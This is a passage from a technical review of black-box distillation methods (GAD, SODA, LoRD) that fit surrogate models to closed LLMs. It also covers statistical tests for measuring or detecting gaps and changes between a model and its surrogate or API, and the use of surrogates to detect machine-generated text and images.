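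| Answers from | Score on LMSYS prompts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before distillation | 50.0 | 322 |
| Qwen2.5-14B with SeqKD | 50.6 | 319 |
| Qwen2.5-14B with GAD | 52.1 | 439 |
| GPT-5-Chat, the teacher | 51.7 | 329 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that the GAD student became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. But the student was only 1.7 points behind before distillation. If the reference answer got 8 marks, that gap would be about 0.6 of a mark. On Vicuna, one of three further sets of prompts, the undistilled student was ahead by 50.0 to 49.9. The test barely separated the original 14-billion-parameter open model from GPT-5-Chat, so it can't establish that distillation made them equal. Harder questions might reveal a large difference.

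Length may also have raised the GAD student's scores, since its answers were a third longer than the teacher's and the instructions to GPT-4o list "level of detail" among the qualities to reward. Chi and colleagues also used GPT-4o scores to help choose which saved version of each model to report, which tends to inflate the results.

The evidence that GAD beats plain fine-tuning is better. GAD scored higher than SeqKD for all five students on all four sets of prompts. In almost every comparison with SeqKD or the untrained model, human judges preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative's less than 30% of the time. The judges didn't compare the students with GPT-5-Chat.

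The size of GAD's advantage over SeqKD depends on the judge. Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with three open models as judges. For Qwen2.5-7B, GAD's average lead was 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points, compared with about 1.7 in the original tests. The judges gave the same untrained student averages of 48.1, 41.5 and 42.4, so switching judges changed the score more than any training method did.

Distilling the 14-billion-parameter student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, while Zeng and colleagues' smaller detection surrogate took minutes. The method needs its warm-up. When the discriminator was not warmed up, Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.0 on LMSYS prompts, below SeqKD's 49.2 and the full method's 50.8.

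### SODA and LoRD

*SODA* drops the discriminator and collects the surrogate's mistakes only once. Before any training, the base surrogate answers every prompt. Each of these answers becomes the rejected half of a pair, with the target's answer as the preferred half. After a warm-up on the target's text, the surrogate trains on the pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β log [Q(y) / Q_w(y)] − β log [Q(ŷ) / Q_w(ŷ)])

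Here y is the target's answer, ŷ is the base surrogate's, and Q_w is the surrogate just after the warm-up. Plain fine-tuning only raises the probability of the target's answers, while this loss also lowers the probability of the surrogate's own answers.

With GPT-5-Chat as the target, SODA matched or beat GAD's scores in 15 of 16 combinations of student and prompt set, by 0.9 points on average. Training Qwen2.5-7B on eight H100s took about 4 hours with SODA and 40 with GAD, and used 36.6 gigabytes of memory per GPU rather than 50.4. These savings are more convincing than the lead in quality, because the GAD scores come from the original paper, where the students sampled their answers at temperature 0.8, while SODA's students always output the most likely token. SODA also reports no scores for the 14-billion-parameter model, on which GAD's claim of parity rests. SODA assumes that the target's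 answer is nearly always better than the base surrogate's, which is least certain for a student that starts as close to its teacher as that model does.

The surrogate's own mistakes worked best as negative examples. On LMSYS prompts, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen surrogate scored 49.2 with them, 48.0 with answers from a Llama model and 47.7 with deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini. Replacing them with fresh answers from the surrogate partway through training lowered the score to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on when they were replaced. The paper's explanation is that the improved surrogate's answers are no longer clearly worse than the target's, which weakens the contrast. But if the aim were to match the target, this loss of contrast would be a sign of success.

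In fact SODA's loss doesn't have the target's distribution as its optimum. Ma and colleagues' result about pairwise scores applies to it too, and gives the ideal solution as

Q(y) ∝ Q_w(y) · [P(y) / Q₀(y)]^(1/β)

where Q₀ is the base surrogate. SODA sets β to 0.1, so it raises the ratio to the tenth power. Suppose the target chooses between two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the base surrogate with 0.5 and 0.5, and the warm-up has already brought the surrogate to exactly 0.6 and 0.4. Full optimisation would then move it to 0.99 and 0.01. A single epoch presumably stops well short of that, but it pushes in that direction.

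An earlier method called LoRD takes both halves of the pair from the surrogate. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, have the surrogate write two answers to a prompt and then check how training has changed the probability of each. The one whose probability rose more becomes the positive example y⁺ and the other the negative example y⁻, on the reasoning that training towards the target's answer also lifts similar answers. If neither looks good enough, the target's answer takes the positive place. The loss, before a final rescaling, is

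−log [Q(y⁺) / Q(y⁻)] − clip(log [Q(y) / Q(y⁻)])

The second term keeps the surrogate near the target's answer y, but the clipping limits that term's influence. The surrogate therefore learns mostly from text it generated itself, which is meant to make better use of each paid query and to copy less of any watermark in the target's text.

Liang and colleagues tested LoRD with GPT-3.5-turbo as the target and Llama-3-8B as the surrogate. With 64 queries, the surrogate's accuracy on questions about everyday physics rose from 62.2% to 76.0% with plain fine-tuning and to 78.5% with LoRD, compared with 82.8% for the target. With 16 queries, its score on a standard measure of Finnish–English translation rose from 0.085 to 0.173 with plain fine-tuning and to 0.196 with LoRD, compared with 0.252 for the target. The two methods were nearly equal for Czech, and there was no statistical difference between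 them for summarisation. The experiments needed only two A100 GPUs. The results suggest that LoRD has a modest advantage over plain fine-tuning when queries are very scarce, on narrow tasks and against a target that is now several generations old.

They also state that LoRD and plain fine-tuning would both converge to the target's distribution if the loss fell to zero. But the loss in plain fine-tuning can't fall below the target's entropy, so it can reach zero only if the target always gives the same answer to a prompt. The claim therefore doesn't show how well either method reproduces a target whose answers vary.

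### Better answers or a closer match

GAD's ideal objective would make the two aims coincide if the surrogate could represent the target perfectly, but in the experiments they diverged. The SeqKD student's answers shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat's than the GAD student's did, and were closer to them in length, yet they scored lower. Chi and colleagues interpret this as SeqKD overfitting to local patterns while GAD captures the teacher's overall style. But the GAD student scored above its teacher on all four sets of prompts, which a faithful copy wouldn't do.

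GAD also did not make the two models hard to tell apart. In one run by Ma and colleagues, the discriminator identified the teacher's answer in 89.4% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the teacher's answers had appeared in earlier epochs, so the discriminator may have memorised some of them, and the figure for new prompts could be lower.

In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, the teacher writes a checklist by comparing its own answers with the student's attempts, and each attempt earns a reward for the items it satisfies. During training, the student's word choices first became more like the teacher's, then less like them, even as its accuracy on competition mathematics kept rising. The teacher's log-probabilities were a poor guide to correctness, ranking a correct attempt above an incorrect one only 35% of the time. *EvoOPD* (2026) moves further from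 imitation by rewarding the student when a verifier marks its answers correct and using the teacher for written feedback.

Which aim matters depends on what the surrogate is used for. A surrogate that solves problems in the target's place has to continue from its own mistakes, so these methods can help it even if its style drifts. A surrogate in a detector only scores text that somebody else wrote, so exposure bias doesn't arise, and mode-seeking can do harm. The surrogate that settled on lists gives prose a probability of 0.01 where the target gives 0.495, an error of 3.9 in log-probability. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found a similar effect when distilling a model with 1.82 billion parameters into one with 546 million. The student's average log-loss on text was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL.

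## The distribution gap and how to measure it

Even a well-trained surrogate doesn't match its target exactly. Outsiders can close part of the gap with more samples, a wider range of prompts or a better base model. The rest comes from settings and updates that the target's owner controls and may not announce.

### Why a fitted surrogate still differs

The simplest cause is a shortage of samples. Hasan trained a small Qwen surrogate on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 of its target's answers. The similarity in meaning between the two models' answers rose from 0.834 to 0.863, about 0.01 per doubling. Agreement on whether to refuse a request rose only from 86.1% to 87.6%. More data of the same kind may therefore improve general resemblance without correcting particular decisions.

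Narrow prompts cause a different problem, because training on one subject also changes a model's answers on others. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 coding examples and then asked it to continue Wikipedia paragraphs. After one pass over the data, a statistical test distinguished its continuations from the original model's in more than half of trials. A surrogate fitted only on coding prompts would presumably change in the same way on history or medicine, with no samples from the target on those subjects to correct it.

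Limited capacity leaves a gap that more data can't close, as with the small surrogate that couldn't separate lists from prose. But when Gao and colleagues compared the output of 13 models, those from the same family tended to be more similar than those of the same size, which suggests that a base model's training data matters more than its size.

The gap is harder to define when the surrogate and the generator use different tokenizers. A divergence per token assumes that both models choose from the same list of tokens, but one may write "Canberra" as a single token and the other as two. Losses per character are easier to compare. For example, a surrogate with a loss of 0.9 nats per token that averages three characters per token has a loss of 0.30 nats per character. A surrogate with a loss of 1.0 nats per token and four characters per token has a loss of 0.25 nats per character, so it predicts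 text better despite its higher loss per token.

The tokenizer can also leave traces in the text. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that one provider's interface dropped the space at the start of every answer. A test that compares texts character by character flagged the model in every trial. After they restored the space, the test flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

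A model's owner often puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation. A surrogate learns from answers written under these instructions without seeing them, so it can go out of date when the owner changes them, even if the target's weights stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

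Decoding settings that look harmless can still matter. Suppose a surrogate reproduces a model's probabilities perfectly, but the interface samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 99% of the probability, as newer Claude models do. Removing the other tokens scales up the remaining probabilities by a factor of up to 1/0.99. The KL divergence from the interface's output to the surrogate is then up to log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats per token. In the other direction it is infinite, because the surrogate can produce tokens that the interface never produces.

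Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changes a model's style, refusals and the variety of its answers. A surrogate whose base model had different post-training, or none, must learn these traits from the generator's samples. That may be why Falcon-7B-Instruct worked much better than plain Falcon-7B as a surrogate for kNNProxy.

Finally, the target may change after the outsider collects the samples. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, and recorded the log-probabilities of the first token of each reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of the providers they asked, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. But 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models, and they found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints, so the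 study doesn't show that leading closed models change this often.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), found lasting changes at 8 of 53 inexpensive endpoints in 23 days. In one case, the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model, as its public changelog confirmed. The paper also cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025, which affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. Anyone who collected samples during such a period would have fitted a surrogate to a mixture of two distributions.

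### How small errors add up

By the chain rule for KL divergence, the errors at successive tokens add up:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ average of KL(P(· | y₁, …, y_{t−1}) ‖ Q(· | y₁, …, y_{t−1})), summed over positions t

The averages are taken over openings that the target writes. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, so the surrogate typically gives a passage of that length from the target a probability about 150 times lower than the target does (e⁵ ≈ 148).

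A gap of 0.01 nats is hard to notice at a single token. Suppose the target chooses between two words with a probability of 0.50 each, and the surrogate with probabilities of 0.43 and 0.57. Someone who knew both sets of probabilities and saw one choice could correctly guess which model made it only 53.5% of the time. After seeing 500 independent choices from the same model, they would guess correctly about 94% of the time.

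Two models can therefore be nearly identical word by word and still be easy to tell apart by the page.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction r of answers, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. For n = 5,000, this chance is 5% when r is about 0.0006, so finding no cases in 5,000 answers shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.06%, or one in 1,670. A service that handles a million requests a day could still produce nearly 600 cases daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million answers with no cases.

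A surrogate can't learn a behaviour from the target if its samples don't contain it. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers has a 61% chance of being absent from 5,000 samples. Leaving it out adds at most 0.0001 to the total variation distance between the surrogate and the target, so an overall measure of the gap wouldn't reveal the omission.

The 0.06% limit also applies only to prompts like the ones in the sample. If the target misbehaves only after a particular phrase, and none of the prompts contains that phrase, even five million answers won't show the misbehavior.

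### Why held-out loss isn't enough

Held-out loss includes the target's unknown entropy. A loss of 1.00 nats per token could mean that the surrogate is 0.02 nats away from a target with an entropy of 0.98, or 0.50 nats away from a target with an entropy of 0.50.

If the interface returns the log-probability of each chosen token, the average of log P(y) − log Q(y) over the target's answers estimates the divergence directly. With text alone, a second surrogate can provide a lower limit on the first surrogate's divergence. Suppose the first has a loss of 1.00 nats and the second has a loss of 0.90 on the same answers. The target's entropy can't be above 0.90, so the first surrogate must be at least 0.10 nats from the target.

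### Training a classifier to tell the models apart

Other tests avoid the unknown entropy by comparing samples from the two models. The most direct one trains a classifier on answers from both and measures its accuracy a on new answers, half from each model. If A is the set of answers that the classifier attributes to the target, then

a = ½ · P(A) + ½ · [1 − Q(A)] = ½ + ½ · [P(A) − Q(A)]

The difference P(A) − Q(A) can't exceed the total variation, so the total variation is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 80% implies a total variation of at least 0.6. An accuracy of 50% implies nothing, because the models may match or the classifier may be poor.

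In Hasan's Qwen experiment, one classifier's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 59.8% after the surrogate was fine-tuned, which lowers the minimum total variation from 0.56 to 0.20. A second classifier averaged only 58.4% before fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 12 points across three training runs, so even the unfitted surrogate would have looked close to its target under that classifier.

Hasan turns this kind of test into a formal definition. A challenger secretly picks either the target or the surrogate. An adversary sends it up to q prompts, reads the answers and guesses which model wrote them, using at most t units of computation. The adversary's advantage is the absolute difference between its chance of guessing correctly and ½. The surrogate has (ε, q, t, 𝔸)-behavioural indistinguishability if no adversary in a stated class 𝔸 has an advantage above ε on a stated distribution of prompts.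 For a classifier that sees one answer, an advantage of ε implies a total variation of at least 2ε.

The definition is useful because it makes people specify who is trying to tell the models apart, and with what resources. The experiments cover only a few adversaries, so the advantages measured are lower bounds on ε. The classifiers also judge one answer at a time, although the definition allows q answers. If a classifier is right 59.8% of the time, and its errors are independent and equally common for both models, a majority vote of its verdicts on 25 answers from the same model would be right about 84% of the time.

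Hasan also showed a Llama judge pairs of answers and asked it which one the Qwen target had written. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and Hasan kept only the pairs for which it chose the same answer both times. On these pairs, fine-tuning the surrogate reduced the judge's accuracy from 65.8% to 58.1%. The remaining differences were most visible in formatting, noisy prompts, technical subjects and coding.

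This filter overstates how well the judge could tell the models apart. The judge was consistent on 64.4% of pairs before fine-tuning and 53.4% after it. With random guesses on the rest, its overall accuracy would have been 60.2% before and 54.3% after. Paired answers also give a judge more information than single ones, so an accuracy of a shows only that the total variation is at least a − ½. This lower bound fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

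### Comparing samples with a kernel

Gao and colleagues' test needs no trained classifier, only a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two texts are. Theirs counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. From it they compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity of two target answers) + (average similarity of two surrogate answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one target and one surrogate answer)

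Suppose the target answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the surrogate gives each answer half the time. Two target answers agree 58% of the time, two surrogate answers agree 50% of the time, and a target answer agrees with a surrogate answer 50% of the time. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08, and it would be 0 if the models matched. To check whether an estimate could be due to chance, we can shuffle the pooled answers into two random groups many times and count how often the groups differ by at least as much as the original samples.

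Gao and colleagues built the test to check whether companies that host open models serve the published weights. With 25 prompts and an average of ten 50-token answers to each, its median power (the share of trials in which the test detects a real difference) was 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. They applied it to 31 commercial Llama endpoints in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

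Models with different tokenizers have to be compared by character rather than by token, which weakens the test. The test still distinguished every pair among the 13 models in all trials, except for pairs within the Llama family, where its power was around 75%. It should therefore easily distinguish a surrogate from its target before fitting if the surrogate is built on an unrelated base model.

After a surrogate is fitted, its estimated distance from the target is more informative than the result of an equality test. A surrogate nearly always differs from its target somewhere, and a test that can detect the difference will reject equality given enough samples. A pass may only mean that there were too few samples. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing on three unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It warns against treating a pass as proof that a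 service is faithful, because the test covers only the samples it compared.

This kernel also misses some differences between models, however many samples are used. Suppose one model writes "black cat" or "white dog", each half the time, and another writes "black dog" or "white cat", each half the time. At each position, every word has the same frequency in both models, so the MMD is 0 even though the two models never produce the same phrase.

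### Ranking the target's answers among the surrogate's

Zhu and colleagues use a local model's probabilities as well as its text. Their rank-based uniformity test has four steps:

1. Send each of n prompts once to the hidden model, and generate 100 answers to it locally.
2. Score every answer by how surprising the local model finds it. At each token, take the rank of the chosen token in the local model's predictions (1 for the most likely), then average the logarithms of these ranks over the answer.
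3. Compute r, the fraction of the 100 local answers that score lower than the hidden model's answer, breaking ties at random. If 83 score lower, r is 0.83.
4. Test whether the n values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the two models are the same.

The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which compares the sorted values r₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ r₍ₙ₎ with evenly spaced ones:

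ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]², summed over i from 1 to n

Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the MMD test by simulating a dishonest provider that sends some requests to an altered model. Each test was limited to 100 requests, with answers of up to 30 tokens. The scores below are each test's power, averaged over every share of altered requests from none to all. Both tests were set to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, so a score near 0.05 means the test flagged the dishonest provider hardly more often than it would flag an honest one.

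| Alteration | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B compressed to 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B compressed to 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B compressed to 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B compressed to 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B compressed to 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Mistral-7B with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.895 | 0.802 |

The rank-based test did better on the larger changes, but neither test reliably detected 8-bit compression. With 100 short answers, these tests can rule out large differences but not small ones.

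The audit by Zhu and colleagues requires a genuine local copy of the model, so it works only for open models. But an outsider could replace that copy with a fitted surrogate and use the values of r to see how the surrogate differs from the target. If the values cluster near 1, the target's answers are less likely under the surrogate than the surrogate's own answers, as would happen if the surrogate had concentrated on a few modes. If they cluster near 0, the surrogate probably spreads its probability too widely. Evenly spread values of r would suggest a match but not prove it, because the score reduces each answer to a single number and different distributions of text can produce the same scores.

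### Noticing when the target has changed

Running these tests every hour would be expensive, but Chauvin and colleagues found a cheaper way to detect updates. They look for prompts on which the target's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, rounding and other small variations in the computation make the target return sometimes one token and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing.

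In a test on slightly altered open models, the method detected the alterations with an AUROC of 0.90, using five prompts and three samples per prompt. Hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The best version of Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 at $67 a year. However, the cheaper method works best at temperature 0, which the newest Claude models and GPT-6 Astra don't allow. Users of these models may have to run larger tests less often.

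### What a small gap implies

Privacy researchers use "indistinguishability" in a different sense, to mean that no one can tell a model trained on a particular record from one trained without it. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how well anyone can tell them apart, and membership-inference attacks test how well people can do it in practice. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) argues against the common practice of treating good results on either as evidence that a model won't reproduce protected training text, such as private emails or copyrighted books.

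Their reason is that indistinguishability depends on how much a record changes a probability, while extraction depends on how high the probability is. Suppose a model would complete a famous passage with probability 0.40 if one copy of the book were missing from its training data, and 0.41 if that copy were included. The copy makes almost no difference, yet a user could expect to get the passage within two or three attempts. Now suppose that training on a private email raises the probability of its text from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰. The text becomes ten billion times more likely, but its probability is still far too low for anyone to extract the email.

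Liu and colleagues also give theorems stating that neither property guarantees the other. But the proofs compare upper bounds on the two risks rather than the risks themselves, so cases like these are more convincing.

They propose to measure extraction by the number of attempts it takes. A model is (l, b)-inextractable if obtaining any protected run of l tokens takes at least 2ᵇ attempts on average. They estimate b from the rank of each correct token in the model's predictions. A token of rank r can't have a probability above 1/r at any temperature, because r − 1 other tokens are at least as likely. If 45 tokens of a 50-token passage rank first and five rank second, the chance of extracting it in one attempt is at most (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, so b = 5.

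A surrogate can't replace the target in this calculation. It may never have been trained on the protected passage, which a few thousand ordinary answers are unlikely to contain. A classifier could fail to distinguish the two models' everyday answers even if only the target had memorised the passage.

For detection scores, the theorem by Zeng and colleagues does try to derive a guarantee from a small gap. It concerns the score that Fast-DetectGPT gives a passage X under a model f:

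d(X, f) = [log p_f(X) − μ] / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of alternative passages, made by redrawing each token from f's predictions at that position. They assume that under the target's own probabilities, machine-written passages score higher than human-written ones by at least Δ. The theorem then says that with enough fine-tuning samples, and with probability 1 − δ,

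|d(X, surrogate) − d(X, target)| ≤ Δ/3

In the worst case, the surrogate scores a machine-written passage too low by Δ/3 and a human-written one too high by Δ/3. This leaves a gap of Δ/3, so a detector could still separate them.

The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. It requires a close fit on almost every passage, no very improbable tokens, and a shared vocabulary, which Llama-2 and GPT-4 don't have.

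Even with these assumptions, the proof is incomplete because it bounds the differences in log p_f(X) and μ but not the difference in σ. If the numerator is 6 under both models but σ is 2 for one and 3 for the other, the scores are 3 and 2. The bound on μ is also very loose. For a divergence of 0.01 nats per token and Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it allows an error of about 1 nat per token, or nearly 500 nats over a 500-token passage.

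The formula for the required number of samples also appears to be inverted. As printed, the number grows with Δ divided by the length of the passage, so a smaller difference between human and machine writing would require fewer samples, whereas the proof's reasoning implies it would require more. The evidence for DALD is therefore its measured detection rates rather than the theorem.

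## Detecting machine-made text and images with an aligned surrogate

A surrogate fitted for detection is useful only if its log-probabilities separate machine-written from human-written text. They often do, because a generator mostly picks tokens it gives a high probability, while people choose words to suit their meaning. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) add in *Fast-DetectGPT* that a model learns the habits of human writers as a group, and any single writer departs from them.

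### The Fast-DetectGPT score

A passage's log-probability alone is a poor guide to who wrote it, because a recipe is more predictable than a poem whoever the author is. Fast-DetectGPT's score, d(x) = [log p(x) − μ] / σ, corrects for this by comparing each token with the alternatives at the same position. The model samples these alternatives independently, so their mean log-probability μ is minus the sum of the model's next-token entropies, and σ² is the sum of the variances at each position. Computing the score takes one pass of the model, whereas DetectGPT has to score about a hundred rewordings of each passage. In a speed test by Bao and colleagues, DetectGPT took 22 hours and Fast-DetectGPT took four minutes.

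Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at every position of a 100-token passage. Then μ is −80.2 and σ is 7.03. A passage that uses the tokens 80, 15 and 5 times has a log-probability of −64.2, so

d = (−64.2 + 80.2) / 7.03 = 2.3

A passage that uses them 70, 20 and 10 times scores 0.

Bao and colleagues found that machine-written passages typically scored about 3 and human-written ones about 0. A generator that draws each token from exactly the scoring model's probabilities has an expected score of 0 rather than 3, because μ is the average log-probability of such draws. To score higher, it has to favour likely tokens more strongly than the scoring model does, for instance because someone lowered its temperature. In the example, a temperature of 0.8 raises the expected score to 1.6 for 100 tokens and 3.2 for 400. The score grows with length because the excess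 log-probability is proportional to the number of tokens, while σ grows only with its square root.

A detector needs a difference between machine and human scores, and the choice of scoring model changes both. Suppose the target samples from the probabilities above at temperature 1, people use the three tokens with frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a surrogate gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. For 100 tokens, the expected scores are:

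| Scoring model | Target's text | Human text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 0 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| The surrogate | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The mismatched surrogate still separates the two, but less cleanly, and it needs a different cut-off. At a cut-off of 1.5, scoring with the surrogate would catch about nine in ten of the target's passages, while scoring with the target itself would catch fewer than one in ten. Anyone who refits or replaces a surrogate therefore has to set the cut-off again.

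Fast-DetectGPT can also use two models, one to propose the alternative tokens and another to score them. When five open models each scored their own text, the average AUROC was 0.989. With two fixed surrogates, GPT-J to propose and GPT-Neo-2.7B to score, the average was 0.968. The same pair reached 0.962 on text from ChatGPT and 0.906 on text from GPT-4. Using the closest match didn't always give the best detection, since having GPT-J propose the alternatives for GPT-Neo's own text raised the AUROC from 0.994 to 0.998.

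### What fitting added in DALD

Zeng and colleagues used their fitted surrogates to compute this score on three sets of text, each with 150 human and 150 machine texts: answers to biomedical questions (PubMed), news articles (XSum) and short stories (WritingPrompts). The target models were 2023 and early 2024 versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

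The paper's headline comparison changes two things at once, because its baseline uses GPT-Neo-2.7B while the fitted surrogate is Llama-2-7B. A separate table in the paper keeps Llama-2-7B fixed, which isolates the effect of fitting. The AUROCs were:

| Machine text | GPT-Neo-2.7B, unfitted | Llama-2-7B, unfitted | Llama-2-7B, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, PubMed | 0.8179 | 0.7995 | 0.9785 |
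| GPT-4, XSum | 0.9136 | 0.7072 | 0.9954 |
| GPT-4, WritingPrompts | 0.9521 | 0.9299 | 0.9980 |
| ChatGPT, PubMed | 0.9309 | 0.9051 | 0.9853 |

With the same base model before and after, fitting raised the AUROC on GPT-4's biomedical answers from 0.7995 to 0.9785, a slightly larger gain than in the headline comparison. But before fitting, Llama-2 was a worse detector than GPT-Neo, and much worse on news, despite being larger and newer. Part of the gain therefore comes from making up for a poorly suited base model.

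Fitting improved GPT-Neo itself only slightly. On Claude 3 text, its AUROC rose from 0.890 to 0.900 for biomedical answers, from 0.983 to 0.985 for news and from 0.945 to 0.952 for stories. Fitted Llama-2 did better than fitted GPT-Neo on answers and stories, but on news even the unfitted GPT-Neo scored slightly higher than fitted Llama-2 (0.983 against 0.977).

The Claude 3 figures need caution because the paper's tables are inconsistent. Three tables give scores of 0.9630, 0.9942 and 0.9424 for what appears to be the same experiment, using a fitted Llama-2-7B on Claude 3's biomedical answers. The unfitted score is about 0.888 wherever it appears, so fitting raised the score by 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the table.

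Zeng and colleagues also report that detection improved from 0.684 to 0.908 on GPT-4's solutions to programming problems and from 0.881 to 0.996 on its German prose. Both comparisons are with the standard Fast-DetectGPT setup, so they again don't separate the effect of fitting from that of changing the base model.

### Masking part of an image and filling it in

The mask-and-fill detector of Bai and colleagues identifies generated images without using log-probabilities. It masks part of a picture, has the surrogate fill in that part several times, and flags the picture as generated if the restorations are unusually accurate. This relies on the surrogate restoring the target's pictures more accurately than it restores photographs.

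The best of the four measures of accuracy they tried was the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

where 255 is the largest value a pixel can take. If restored pixels are typically off by 20, the PSNR is 22.1 decibels, and if they are off by 10, it is 28.1. This choice mattered at least as much as fitting the surrogate. On images from Guided Diffusion, a generator from 2021, the fitted surrogate's AUROC was 0.94 with PSNR and 0.56 with a measure of structural similarity.

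The main results use average precision, which ranks the images from most to least suspicious, records the share of generated images among those ranked so far at each generated image, and averages these shares. The surrogate method averaged 86.61 out of 100 over eight generator settings, which come from only four generators. The best earlier method, a classifier that examines small patches, averaged 82.30. (The paper's text once gives 86.81 for the surrogate method, but its individual results average 86.61.) The surrogate method did best on Guided Diffusion, at 92.97, and worst on the original DALL-E, at 75.98, where a patch classifier scored slightly higher.

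Guided Diffusion also provides the clearest evidence that fitting helps. With the cut-off set to catch 95% of the generated images, an unfitted Stable Diffusion surrogate wrongly flagged 47.9% of real images. Fine-tuning it on Guided Diffusion's output cut this to 23.6%. The rate was 10.8% when Guided Diffusion itself filled in the gaps, so fine-tuning removed about two thirds of the extra errors caused by using a surrogate. But Guided Diffusion was a poor surrogate for other generators. It wrongly flagged 67.8% of real images when the task was to catch DALL-E's images, and 77.7% when the task was to catch those of Glide, another early generator.

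Bai and colleagues also built a harder test from DALL-E 3 images paired with similar real ones. People identified the generated images with 72% accuracy. The paper gives no score for its detector on this set, so its evidence for the method comes from much older generators.

Even a perfect surrogate can't raise detection above a limit set by the difference between generated and real content. If the total variation distance between the two is D, no detector's AUROC can exceed ½ + D − D²/2, a bound that Bai and colleagues quote from earlier work. For D = 0.3, the limit is 0.755. Their argument that detection will always be possible assumes that generated and real images will keep differing by a fixed amount, which is the point in dispute.

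### When a worse match detects better

A surrogate can detect a target's text without closely resembling the target. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) used 23 models, without fitting them to the generators, to detect the output of 15 others with DetectGPT's test. The best general detector among the fully trained models was one of the smallest, OPT-125M. Its AUROC averaged only 0.07 below what each generator achieved on its own text. On ChatGPT's text, OPT-125M scored 0.81, while the much larger OPT-6.7B and GPT-J-6B scored 0.58 and 0.45. Checkpoints from the middle of training also beat the finished models.

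Mireshghallah and colleagues' explanation is that a large model fits human writing well, so it gives human writing high probabilities too. A small model gives human writing lower probabilities but still finds the output of bigger models predictable, so the difference between the two is wider. This doesn't refute the case for fitting, because they didn't fit any of their detectors to a target. But it helps explain why an unfitted GPT-Neo-2.7B could be a stronger baseline than Llama-2-7B, and it means that resemblance to the target is an unreliable way to choose a base model.

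The choice of surrogate matters more with newer generators. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on text from five open models released in 2025 and 2026, including Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral Small 4. When OLMo-3.1-32B generated the text, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC ranged from 0.230 with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 as the scoring model to 0.825 with Falcon-7B, an open model from 2023. A score of 0.230 is worse than guessing, because the detector usually ranks human text as more machine-like than generated text.

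They trace much of the trouble to prompts. Early tests often had an open model simply continue a human opening, whereas real users give instructions that the detector never sees. When Fast-DetectGPT uses two models, the numerator of its score, per token, equals

(cross-entropy between the two models' predictions) − (average surprisal of the passage)

where surprisal is the negative log-probability of a token. On most of the datasets, giving the generator an instruction made the cross-entropy fall but hardly changed the surprisal. Machine-written passages therefore scored lower, close to human ones. With OLMo-3.1-32B as the generator, the average AUROC fell from 0.715 without instructions to 0.515 with them.

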